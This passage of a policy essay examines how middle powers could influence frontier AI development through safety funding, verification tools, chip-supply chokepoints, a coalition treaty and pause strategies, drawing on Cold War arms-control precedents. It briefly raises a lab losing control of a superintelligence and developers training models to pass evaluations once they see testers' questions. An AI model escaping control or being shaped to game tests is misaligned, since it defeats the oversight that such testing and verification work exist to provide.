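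Other wealthy states have spent less. Canada founded its safety institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, in a package that set aside C$2 billion for computing power. Singapore's institute grew out of a research centre that started with S$50 million in 2022. In 2025 the European Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for help assessing dangerous capabilities, including loss of control, while planning to raise €20 billion for very large AI data centres. The Gulf states have invested mainly in data centres and AI companies.

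The leading companies have far larger budgets. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, or roughly $83 million an hour. The Alignment Project's entire budget would cover less than half an hour of this, and the British institute's extra £120 million about two hours. The comparison exaggerates the gap in research spending, since capital spending buys chips and buildings that mostly serve customers, while safety grants mostly pay people. Still, the gap is large enough that a state is unlikely to contribute much by running experiments on the largest models. It can do more by funding mathematicians and economists whose ideas don't fit any company's plans.

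### What money can and cannot buy

Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff, but Britain can't make a foreign company hand over a model. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* attributes this to Politico, which cited two anonymous sources. By October the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the government had spent weeks working with Washington and the developers to keep the institute's access.

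A wealthy state could make it easier for developers to give outside testers access to their models by funding a secure testing facility. Developers worry that testers will leak their models, and testers worry that developers who see their questions will train the models to pass. A secure facility could let testers use a model without being able to copy it, and could hide their questions from the developer. Engineers would still have to persuade both sides that the facility worked.

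Similar technology could help states verify an agreement to limit training. An inspector would need to know whether a data centre was training a forbidden model, but its owner wouldn't want to reveal everything the chips were doing. Under one proposal, the owner would keep a record that it couldn't later alter, and the inspector would rerun random samples of the work on trusted computers. The United States and China would be unlikely to trust each other's inspection equipment, so a third country might be the best place to develop it. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals worth around $10 million, lists neutral verification as one possible role for middle powers.

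Sweden and Norway did something like this for nuclear tests. In 1976 Sweden proposed an international Group of Scientific Experts to work out how to detect underground explosions with earthquake sensors. Swedish and Norwegian seismologists led much of the work, which included worldwide trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995. When governments negotiated a complete test ban in the 1990s, they based much of the ban's monitoring network on the group's designs. The ban has never formally taken effect, but the network has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

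Although the seismologists didn't persuade the nuclear powers to stop testing, their work meant that nobody had to spend a decade developing monitoring equipment once those powers were willing. Governments might become willing to limit AI suddenly, after an accident, so developing verification tools in advance may be the best use of a rich country's money. Leicht's objection also applies less to this work, because a device for checking a limit on training doesn't help anyone train a model faster.

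### Who controls the chip supply

A state could also withhold something the leaders need. The chip industry has several such chokepoints, most of them in countries that don't lead in AI. The replacement times in the table are rough estimates based on how long similar projects have taken.

| Input | Main suppliers | Time a leader would need to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | A decade or more |
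| Manufacturing of AI processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | Three to five years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | Two to four years |
| Light-sensitive chemicals and other materials | Several Japanese companies | One to three years |

Chatham House calls ASML the only provider of extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the smallest features on a chip. ASML shipped prototypes of these machines in 2006, but chipmakers began mass production with them only in 2019. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype that hadn't yet made a working chip. The United States would have a head start on China because ASML makes the machines' light sources in San Diego, but the country would still need the other parts, including mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make.

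If the Dutch refused to sell new machines, chipmakers could keep using the ones they have and maintain roughly their present output, but they couldn't expand as planned. If ASML also withdrew its engineers and spare parts, output would start to fall, probably within months.

Taiwan could act faster, since its factories make the chips themselves. TSMC announced an advanced plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024, helped by American subsidies and its own experience. In 2025 it still had to send AI processors from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. If Taiwan stopped exporting, American companies would therefore still have some processors, but for a while they might have trouble turning them into finished products.

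AI processors need stacks of very fast memory. In 2025, two Korean companies made about four-fifths of this memory, and the American company Micron made most of the rest. Micron's memory plants are largely in Taiwan and Japan, so a coalition that included both could also cut off part of Micron's output. Micron expected its first new plant in Idaho to start producing in 2027.

Japanese companies make around nine-tenths of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines print on. It deteriorates within about a year, so chipmakers can't build up large stocks. This gives Japan a chokepoint, but using it even once reduces some of its value, because buyers look for other sources. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chip materials to South Korea. Korean chipmakers bought photoresist from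 a Japanese-owned plant in Belgium, found other suppliers and developed local substitutes. They avoided a serious interruption, partly because Japan kept approving some shipments. By the time Japan lifted the controls in 2023, Korea depended on it less.

### How the United States could retaliate

Chipmakers in Taiwan, Korea and Japan all use American design software and American machines for depositing, etching and inspecting chip layers. Washington could cut these off, but that would leave American AI companies with even fewer chips, which is what the suppliers wanted. Washington would more likely retaliate in another area.

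The United States has many ways to retaliate against supplier countries. South Korea and Japan rely on American troops for their defence, and Taiwan relies on American weapons and the hope of American help against an invasion. American companies have about 70% of the European cloud market. The United States buys goods from Canada worth nearly a fifth of Canada's economic output, while its exports to Canada are worth little more than 1% of American output. Few of the suppliers could win a contest of retaliation with the United States on their own, and Taiwan would be risking its existence if it tried.

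A recent dispute between the Netherlands and China, the other leading state, shows how quickly retaliation can work. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes cheap, old-fashioned chips for cars. Within days China stopped Nexperia's Chinese plant from exporting, and carmakers began to run short because nobody could replace even these simple chips in time. The Dutch suspended their order after seven weeks.

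### How much a cut-off would slow the frontier

Withholding chips could still slow AI far more than a ban on training in the same countries. Suppose that, without a cut-off, the world's AI computing power would double every seven months and very powerful AI would arrive in 18 months. Suppose also that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as in Gan's model. The table shows how long very powerful AI would take to arrive if a chip cut-off began today and lasted until then.

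| What suppliers withhold | New chips still reaching developers | Length of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Growing as usual | 18 months |
| New lithography machines | Production stays at today's rate | About 21 months |
| Korean memory | A fifth of today's production | About 26 months |
| All new AI chips | None | About 29 months |

On these assumptions, even a complete cut-off delays the frontier by only 11 months, because developers keep the chips they already have. But that is far longer than the week or so that a pause by one such country might achieve. The row for lithography machines probably overstates the short-run effect, since a new machine takes many months to start producing chips. The row for memory doesn't account for stocks or the possibility of redesigning chips to use less memory.

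The calculation also treats the two leading states as one. China already can't buy ASML's best machines and makes some of its own AI chips, so an embargo on everybody would set the United States back more than China. The result would resemble an American slowdown while China continued. To reduce the danger instead of changing who leads, the suppliers would have to find something China needs as badly, or get China to agree.

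### An agreement among middle powers

ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture have proposed a treaty that would let countries outside the lead use this kind of pressure together. They don't assume that the United States or China would cooperate at the start. They argue that a middle power's usual alternative, which they call the "Vassal's Wager", is to ally itself with one of the two and hope that its ally keeps control of superintelligence and then respects its independence, though it can't ensure either.

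Members would limit dangerous AI research and accept inspections to verify compliance. The proposal could borrow these rules from an existing draft, such as the treaty discussed earlier that puts the United States and China on its governing council. It would add a new requirement that members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of their AI services.

A country outside the treaty that pursued dangerous research would face penalties that grew with the danger, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves. The treaty would define these steps in advance so that outsiders would know what to expect. It would also require all members to act together so that an outsider couldn't single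 out one of them to punish, which matters a great deal for a country in Canada's position.

The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Until then, a country could sign without starting a trade war it was bound to lose. The economic target looks reachable, since the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together produce around 30% of the world's output. But they have only about 9% of its people, so they would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia and Brazil, to meet the population target. Taiwan would be hard to include because most governments don't recognise it as a state.

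Pressure on outsiders would rise as the treaty grew. Each new member would leave them with one fewer market to sell to and one fewer supplier to buy from, and would spread the harm from any retaliation across more states. The hope behind the proposal is that the two leading states would eventually see that either could badly weaken the other by joining, and that the last one outside would have to give in.

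Trade restrictions have helped bring the United States into a treaty before. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined. American chemical companies warned that they could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in exports a year, and in April 1997 the Senate approved the convention days before it came into force. However, the United States had helped negotiate the convention and was already destroying its chemical weapons. The chemical companies also didn't want to make such weapons, whereas several of America's largest companies want very much to build superintelligence.

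Roussel and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how large a penalty would have to be. In their trust problem between evenly matched states, with C at 2, a penalty worth about a fifth of the value of winning would make each state willing to slow down even while the other raced. Once both had slowed down, neither would want to race again, so the penalty would mainly be needed to get them out of the race. This supports the hope of a sudden change from racing to cooperation. But a ban, unlike the model's slower pace, would leave neither state a chance of winning, and a government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might think a fifth of the value of winning was more than it could lose from any embargo.

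The proposal concedes this. It says diplomacy and trade might be enough if countries acted early, but even full economic isolation might fail once a superpower believed superintelligence was close. Members would then have to rely on the threat of force. Britain and France have nuclear weapons, but it is hard to believe that either would attack American data centres, and an American president probably wouldn't believe it. Members would also find it hardest to agree early, when pressure would work best, because fewer of them would be frightened.

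Even without retaliation, countries that joined would give up some or all American AI services just as their companies and hospitals were coming to rely on them. Each member would also be strongly tempted to leave, since Washington could offer chips and the newest models to the first country that did.

### Leicht's case against leverage

Leicht thinks the proposal honestly describes what middle powers would have to do to control AI development, and that those requirements are why nobody should try. He calls it an all-in strategy with no way to back out and large rewards for any member that defects. He doesn't deny that countries in the chip supply chain have power over the leaders, but he calls using that power "economically suicidal" and expects them to consider it only if the next few years go very badly for them.

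He thinks gentler methods are failing too. European rules can change how American companies build their products, because a company that wants to sell in Europe would rather adapt its main product than make a separate one. He argues that this worked for data protection because officials settled the details before most politicians were paying attention. Now the American government watches for foreign rules on its technology companies, and Europeans fear retaliation. He grants that the safety chapter of the European code for general-purpose AI is an effective tool, but he doubts that anyone could enforce it once it became a real burden, and he isn't sure it adds much to California's transparency law.

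Leicht also argues that trying to control American industry from abroad does harm. It makes it easier for opponents in the United States to dismiss safety rules as a European import. Campaigners who ask their country to use its scarce bargaining power on the whole world's behalf also lose influence at home over decisions they could have improved. The same people and money could instead help countries resist cyberattacks and terrorism, or prepare for a future in which American AI companies take much of the income their workers now earn. He would tie defensive technology to Europe's rearmament, which governments are already funding.

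His argument about American opinion is the easiest to question. Large majorities of Americans told pollsters in 2026 that they wanted stricter AI rules, so foreign pressure for safety might have more public support than he expects. But the pollsters didn't ask how Americans would feel about the Netherlands deciding which chips they could have. People who want Congress to impose a rule may still resent a foreign government imposing it, and a president who opposed the rule would welcome the chance to make the dispute about national pride.

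A deeper disagreement is about which danger matters most. Better defences would do little if an American company lost control of a superintelligence. Someone who thinks that outcome likely could agree with Leicht that the odds are long and still prefer a 2% chance of preventing it to a well-defended hospital network. Leicht answers that even then the money and effort would do more good elsewhere, because a middle power might one day gain real influence over AI development, but only if it is strong.

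He still thinks middle powers could affect AI safety. He and Bengio are among the six advisers on the Astralis Foundation's call for proposals, which includes the heading "Using leverage to make AI safer". Advisers may not agree with every line, but the two camps are evidently close enough to work on the same programme.

### Davidson's bargain

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, would use the same chokepoints for a different purpose. He thinks American companies will probably build superintelligence first, and he fears that the United States could then dominate its allies as well as its enemies. His example is an America that produces 99% of the world's output. He advises Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help the United States beat China and to demand continued access to frontier AI in return.

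Allies would make sure the United States had much to lose by abandoning them. They would build data centres for American developers in exchange for guaranteed access to AI models, adopt the models widely, buy shares in the companies and support American foreign policy. Davidson hopes that with access on equal terms, they could stay rich even if they never built a frontier model. AI creates most of its value in combination with factories, workers and trusted brands, many of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies compete on price, much of the profit should go to the owners of those other things.

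To back the bargain with a threat, Davidson says, allies would have to be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking machines to China if the United States refused them access. Later, they might also ask for the means to destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promise. He recognises that these ideas are far outside what politicians now discuss.

Davidson thinks allies should demand a pause if the United States seemed about to achieve total dominance, but only as a stopgap, because the United States might refuse and somebody would build superintelligence eventually. He therefore wants allies to insist that an American superintelligence be unable to help crush them. Verifying this would be very hard. Inspectors would have to check the system's training and make sure no later government could retrain it, replace it or bomb the computers it ran on. He compares this to predicting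 who would win a civil war. The United States would in effect be giving an AI system permanent authority over its army, and Davidson admits this might seem insane to Americans.

A threat to switch to China is useful only if the United States believes it, which is doubtful when the country making it relies on American troops. Taiwan can hardly threaten to supply chips to the country it most fears. The Netherlands might threaten to sell China ASML's chipmaking machines, but they contain American parts that Washington could withhold. Carrying out the threat would also be dangerous, because China would get the chips it lacks most, the American lead would shrink, and both countries would have less time to be careful.

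The bargain's value depends on how likely a loss of control is. An ally with guaranteed access gains something valuable if American developers can keep their systems under control, but otherwise its data centres and money will have sped up the project that destroys it. Davidson lists faster AI development among the drawbacks of his own plan. A country also can't use the same chips to pursue both his bargain and the anti-superintelligence treaty, because it would have to promise the United States a steady supply for the bargain and threaten to cut it off for the treaty.

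### Spending the same money on the race

British policy is already closer to Davidson's advice than to the treaty. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (April 2026), Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said that real leverage comes from being "an indispensable partner" in the world's technology. She wanted to invest £500 million in British AI companies and work more closely with other middle powers, including on security. She called pausing AI a "double betrayal" of British talent and interests.

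Her successors speak more about danger. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, said that no country could deal with the new risks alone and that AI would be a central theme when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He wants the AI Security Institute to help shape international technical standards. This is an easy way for Britain to gain influence, because other countries respect the institute's work and no country has to give up the race to adopt a standard.

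Much of the money still goes to building capacity. Government Technology's *£1.1 billion to back chip firms* describes a plan for AI hardware that includes £750 million for a national supercomputer, more than six times the institute's new funding. The UK government aims to lead in AI and in the hardware behind it, according to the foreword to its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026). Rachel Reeves, Healey's predecessor as Chancellor, wanted the UK to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, according to the UK government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*. Adopting AI is different from racing to build the most powerful system, but it brings more revenue to the companies in that race.

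None of this would put Britain at the frontier, and techUK calls the latest funding for British AI companies modest by global standards. A group of rich countries could try to reach it together. In June 2026 Leicht estimated that allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years and some three million advanced chips to build a competitive frontier model. He thought they could afford it, but that no treasury would agree to spend the money, because there was no clear return and the United States might refuse to sell the chips.

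Such a project would free its members from depending on American models, and they might run it more carefully than a private company would. It would also add a competitor, and if it came close to the lead, the leader would have less room to be careful. Leicht criticises safety campaigners for opposing European computing projects out of this concern, but the concern is reasonable if the project could succeed.

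A country can own a supercomputer without joining the AI race. Academics who study alignment rarely have enough chips to test their ideas on large models, and the British government could reserve a share of its new supercomputer for them. Kendall has already promised British AI companies free time on the country's largest machines, so the government would have to reserve that share before the companies came to depend on the whole supercomputer.

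## What followed when states restrained themselves alone in the past

A pause by one state would matter far more if other governments copied it. Some evidence on whether they would comes from past cases in which governments gave up weapons or products on their own. Three of the best-documented involve the United States and the Soviet Union, which led the world in the weapons they limited.

### Biological weapons, 1969

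On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and keep only research on defences against them. His science advisers had concluded that germs act slowly, spoil in storage and behave unpredictably on a battlefield. Bidgood and Revill note in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (2026) that the American stock was limited and that officials worried about poorer countries acquiring such weapons cheaply. The United States kept its nuclear and chemical weapons, so Nixon gave up little that his generals wanted.

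The diplomatic result was the Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons alone, while the Soviet Union insisted on covering chemical weapons too. Moscow changed its position in 1971, and the two powers signed the convention in April 1972. The United States also tried to show that it had kept its word by destroying its stocks, converting its laboratories and inviting the Soviet health minister to visit one.

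By contrast, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee secretly approved a huge expansion of the country's biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, and its reserve factories could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Nobody could inspect them, because the United States and the Soviet Union had removed on-site checks from the British draft of the treaty.

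In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and kept independent scientists out. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* notes that Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident thirteen years later. Western governments learned the full size of the Soviet bioweapons programme only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

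The evidence that American restraint encouraged the Soviet biological weapons programme is weak. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes the programme in large part to domestic causes. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and scientists who wanted to work on genetic engineering found they could get it started by promising weapons. The documents on the decision are still secret, so this account relies heavily on people who ranked below the leaders who made it.

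The FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas acknowledged this might have strengthened Soviet suspicions. Leitenberg's 2014 testimony concludes from interviews with former officials that the deception didn't affect the Soviet decision.

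Restraint also made the West less watchful. Davis (1999) argues in *Nuclear blindness* that after 1969 Western governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and let their experts retire. A country that stopped training frontier AI could similarly lose the people best able to judge what a rival was building.

Still, the deception did the United States little military harm. Leitenberg found that the Soviet delivery systems couldn't reach the American mainland outside Alaska, although Europe and China were in range, and American nuclear weapons would have deterred an attack. If China secretly kept working toward superintelligence during a joint pause, the United States might have no equivalent protection.

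### The Soviet test moratorium, 1985 to 1987

In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August and asked the United States to join. He extended the moratorium several times, but President Reagan carried on testing. In a leadership paper held by the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Soviet officials counted 23 American tests by December 1986. In a public statement that month, the Soviet Union claimed 24 and warned that Moscow "cannot show unilateral restraint indefinitely" (Los Angeles Times, 1986). After another American test in February 1987, the Soviet Union resumed testing.

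The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* reported that American officials said they couldn't verify Soviet compliance. Small explosions were hard to detect, but earthquake sensors could pick up larger ones, and in July 1986 Gorbachev let private American scientists install sensors near the main Soviet test site. The administration had decided it needed to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, so verification was probably not the main obstacle.

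Bidgood and Revill describe several other reasons for the refusal. The Soviet Union had broken off an earlier moratorium in 1961, and American officials were determined not to be fooled again. The Soviet programme to modernise its nuclear forces had slowed, while the American one was going at full pace. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had finished their tests and that a joint halt would stop America from catching up. Some of his officials also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to block American missile defences, and a Soviet document from 1986 suggests they were partly right. Gorbachev also gave Washington only a day's notice before announcing the moratorium on television, which made it look like propaganda.

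China could make the same complaint about an American pause in AI. If American companies stopped just after finishing a new generation of models, while they had far more chips than their Chinese rivals, China could reasonably say the Americans were asking it to stay behind.

The moratorium had some useful effects later. The two governments held six meetings of testing experts in 1986 and 1987, conducted a joint verification experiment in 1988, and ratified two older treaties on nuclear explosions in 1990. Gorbachev announced another one-year moratorium in October 1991. This time members of Congress from both parties responded with a bill to suspend American tests, which became law a year later. The American moratorium has lasted ever since. Moscow had made much the same offer in 1985, but by 1991 the Cold War was over and the United States had nearly finished its new weapons.

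### The withdrawals of 1991

The quickest response to unilateral restraint came in the autumn of 1991. On 27 September President Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove such weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, take its bombers off alert and cancel several new missiles. He promised to do this whatever the Soviet Union did. Eight days later Gorbachev announced similar measures, which went further in some respects.

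Both leaders had reasons of their own to make the cuts. In August, a group of Soviet officials had detained Gorbachev in a failed coup, and Bush worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. He also wanted to save money. The US Navy was already interested in removing nuclear Tomahawk missiles from its surface ships, and the Gulf War had shown that accurate conventional weapons could do some of the same jobs. An official in Moscow estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save 11 billion roubles during a severe economic crisis.

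Trust made the exchange easier. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev privately, and Bush telephoned him before speaking on television. Still, many senior Soviet officials doubted the offer was genuine. Some of Gorbachev's advisers considered giving up nuclear bombers altogether, but the defence minister, a former air force officer, refused.

The agreement had no inspections and never became a treaty, so neither side could be sure how many warheads the other had destroyed. Outside analysts think Russia still has more than a thousand short-range nuclear weapons. But Bush's motive is encouraging for AI. He worried that the Soviet government would lose control of its weapons, and he gave up some of America's partly so that Gorbachev could secure and dismantle the Soviet ones. An American president who feared an accident in a Chinese AI laboratory could have a similar reason to offer restraint.

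### Two recent attempts

In April 2022 the United States promised not to test missiles that destroy satellites and scatter debris in orbit. It had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, so it gave up little by making this promise. More than 30 countries have made the same promise, but most of them never had such a weapon. Russia and China voted against a United Nations resolution that supported the idea.

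In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's paper, Tong Zhao thinks Moscow and Beijing now resist a sensible proposal from Washington more than they would the same proposal from a third country. He suggests that Washington encourage countries outside the rival blocs, especially in the Global South, to lead. If he is right, a country without frontier AI might be a better sponsor of limits than the United States, whether or not it had paused anything itself.

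In 2019, Russia offered not to deploy ground-launched intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO countries dismissed the offer because they believed Russia had already deployed such a missile, and Moscow ended its moratorium in August 2025. In the same annex, Dmitry Stefanovich argues that the moratorium somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe. He acknowledges that the lack of deployments could also be because Russia wasn't yet able to build many of the missiles.

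### Restraint by states without the weapons

New Zealand never had nuclear weapons, but it was allied with the United States, which did. Its Labour government, elected in 1984, refused to admit ships that carried nuclear weapons or ran on nuclear power. In February 1985 it turned away an American destroyer, the USS Buchanan, because the United States would neither confirm nor deny that its ships carried nuclear weapons. Parliament made the policy law in 1987.

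The United States reduced military cooperation and intelligence sharing, and in 1986 it suspended its promise to defend New Zealand. It didn't impose trade sanctions. American officials wanted to discourage other allies from copying New Zealand's policy, and they mostly succeeded. Australia continued to accept American warships. In 1988, Denmark's parliament voted to remind visiting warships of the country's ban on nuclear weapons, which led to an election and then a compromise.

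New Zealand kept its policy and eventually regained most of its relationship with the United States. After the withdrawals of 1991, American surface ships no longer routinely carried nuclear weapons, and an American destroyer visited in 2016. Difficulties with port visits in Japan and New Zealand were probably one small reason the US Navy was willing to give up the weapons. The case shows that a small ally can refuse to take part in something for decades with bearable consequences, but there is little sign that New Zealand's refusal changed how many weapons anyone built.

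Non-nuclear states tried a collective approach with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt it, and it took effect in 2021. More than 70 countries have joined, but no NATO member and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has done so. Nearly all the countries that joined had already promised not to build nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, so they gave up very little. Supporters hope the ban will gradually make nuclear weapons less respectable. That may take decades, and nuclear-armed states have been modernising their arsenals in the meantime.

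The campaign against landmines achieved more. Belgium banned anti-personnel mines in 1995, Canada led negotiations for a treaty, and 122 countries signed it in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. Even so, the United States hardly used such mines for decades, and world trade in them nearly stopped. Most armies could manage without them. But in 2025, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, five members near Russia (Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania) decided to leave. They had accepted the ban while they felt safe, which suggests that an AI agreement could also lose members in a crisis.

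### Spray cans and embryos

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs, the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States, the largest producer, banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Sweden announced a ban the same year, and Canada and Norway soon followed. Manufacturers could switch to butane, which was cheaper, or to pumps.

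These countries and Finland then pressed for a worldwide limit. European producers resisted for years, and total CFC production began to rise again because other uses were growing. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year the American company DuPont, the world's largest CFC maker, backed international limits, partly because it feared stricter rules at home that wouldn't bind its competitors. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

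The national bans helped, but they took nine years and needed new evidence. They also had the support of DuPont, the largest producer. Sweden probably could not have done the same alone, although its ban gave its diplomats more credibility. DuPont's role is promising for AI, because an American law that bound OpenAI and Google would give them a reason to want similar rules for Chinese companies.

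British politicians prefer the example of the Warnock committee, which proposed the 14-day limit on embryo research in 1984. Baroness Harding called it a British model for governing a global technology and said it had settled public opinion about what scientists ought to do (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). Lord Hunt said the framework gave British embryology a competitive advantage (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Clement-Jones said that a Lords committee had recommended the Warnock approach for AI eight years earlier and that nobody had followed the advice (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

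In 1990, the British Parliament wrote into law a 14-day limit on growing human embryos for research. At least a dozen countries adopted the same limit in laws or guidelines, including China in 2003. The limit did not hold back research until 2016, when scientists first kept embryos alive for nearly that long. Many then wanted to change the rule, and in 2024 Britain's regulator recommended extending it to 28 days.

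The comparison also makes Britain's position in AI look stronger than it is. The world's first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978, so Britain was setting rules for a field in which it led. An American advisory board had suggested the 14-day limit in 1979, and Britain turned the idea into a working system of licences and inspections that other governments could study. It could do the same for AI, but the AI systems it most needed to license would mostly be in California and China.

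### The cases compared

| Case | Who acted | What it gave up | Who followed, and when | Could others check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | United States, leading | Weapons its advisers thought of little use | Treaty in under three years, but the Soviet Union cheated | Hardly |
| Nuclear tests, 1985 | Soviet Union, leading | Testing for about 18 months | Not the United States, until 1992 | Yes, except small tests |
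| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | United States, leading | Most of its short-range weapons | Soviet Union, in eight days | Only partly |
| Satellite-destroying tests, 2022 | United States, leading | Tests it no longer needed | Over 30 states, but not Russia or China | Yes |
| Nuclear ship visits, 1984 | New Zealand, outside the lead | American protection | No other American ally went as far | Mostly |
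| Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | Non-nuclear states | A right most had already given up | Over 70 states, none nuclear-armed | Mostly |
| Landmines, 1995 | Belgium, then Canada and others | A weapon most armies could replace | Most states, from 1997; some have left | Partly |
| CFC sprays, 1978 | United States, leading; Sweden, outside the lead | A gas with cheap substitutes | A few states within about three years; treaty in nine | Mostly |
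| Embryo research, 1990 | Britain, leading in the field | Experiments nobody could yet do | At least a dozen states, over decades | Through licences |

Eight or nine cases can't establish a rule, especially when they are hand-picked. Writers tend to remember restraint that led to a treaty or a famous betrayal, and forget quiet restraint that drew no reaction. In several cases the treaty might have come without the restraint. Bidgood and Revill give a similar warning about their own three cases, which involve only the two superpowers.

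Restraint seems to have spread most easily when the states that followed had little to give up. Many small states joined when they had nothing to give up. Rivals with something to lose joined when they had a substitute or also wanted to stop. Being able to check compliance helped agreements last, but it didn't make states want them, as Reagan's response to the test moratorium shows.

### Whether AI meets the conditions

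Frontier AI doesn't meet the condition of low military value. American agencies are under orders to adopt AI faster, and Chinese leaders can see the same uses. Superintelligence might be different if governments became convinced that nobody could control it. Nixon described biological warfare as having "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", and many AI scientists describe superintelligence in similar terms. But Soviet leaders also knew about the dangers of biological warfare and still expanded their programme, so governments that fear the same technology won't necessarily all give it up.

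During a pause, hospitals and businesses could keep using today's models, and companies could build narrower systems, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins. These would provide many of the benefits that ordinary people expect from more powerful AI, but they wouldn't satisfy a government that wanted superintelligence in order to dominate its rivals.

A violation of an AI pause would be easier to detect than a secret germ laboratory and harder to detect than a large nuclear explosion. Large data centres are visible from space, but a satellite can't show what the chips inside are doing.

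The hardest condition to meet today is a rival that also wants to stop. By 1991 both superpowers had largely finished modernising their nuclear forces, and the Soviet Union was running out of money. In AI, the United States and China are still investing heavily, and new models arrive every few weeks. Bidgood and Revill suggest that restraint has a better chance once development has levelled off. For AI that could be too late, if dangerous systems are built before then. An economic slump or an accident in both countries might make them willing to stop sooner. The Chinese regulators' talks with laboratories about release limits suggest that some officials there might welcome a reason to slow down.

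A government that wanted a rival to copy its pause could improve its chances by following Bidgood and Revill's advice to tell the rival privately first, explain exactly what the measure covers, and choose steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse. Making a pause hard to reverse is a problem for a leading state. The United States would feel safer with a pause it could end within days if China raced ahead, but China would have more reason to believe in one that the United States couldn't easily undo.

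## How one state's pause could become a joint one

A government that pauses can reassure its own people and its rival by announcing in advance what would make it resume. The United States did this with nuclear tests. The 1992 law that suspended them also banned them from October 1996 onward unless another state tested after that date. Because the law was public, Russia and China could see that Congress meant to stop testing and what would allow it to resume.

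### Conditions and deadlines

A government that stops unconditionally sends the clearest signal, because it gives something up whatever its rival does. But the rival then has little incentive to follow, because it benefits from the pause whether or not it stops too.

An offer to stop if others do requires almost nothing of the government making it, so it is easy to doubt. A government that expects a refusal can make the offer for publicity, as American officials suspected Gorbachev of doing. At Davos, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if everyone else joined. A government that wanted a joint pause could hold him to that statement, but he will probably never have to act on it, because everyone else would have to agree first. If ten parties had to agree and each was independently 90% likely to do so, all ten would agree only about 35% of the time. The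 treaty banning all nuclear tests still hasn't taken effect after thirty years because 44 named countries must ratify it first, and some of them, including the United States and China, haven't. A pause that began once the owners of most AI chips had joined would be much easier to start and would stop nearly as much development.

A government can also pause for a fixed term and resume if nobody matches it. On Gan's figures, a leader six months ahead would lose about two-fifths of its capability lead by halting for three months. That sacrifice makes the pause more convincing than an offer, but still leaves the leader ahead. The rival also has a reason to match the pause, because the leader will resume if it doesn't.

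The rival might still benefit from the three-month pause and ask for an extension on the last day. Each time Gorbachev extended his nuclear test moratorium, his deadlines became less believable. A short term also limits what the leader can ask for. China couldn't arrange inspections of its data centres in three months, but it could delay one large training run and declare the planned site. Anthropic's present delay has a minimum term but doesn't depend on what anyone else does, so its rivals lose nothing by ignoring it.

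### The temptation to cheat

Once both countries had stopped, each would be tempted to continue in secret. Gan models this with two countries that have agreed to a three-year pause. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to it and 1 if both race. A country that advances while the other waits gets 3.2, and the one that waits gets 0.6.

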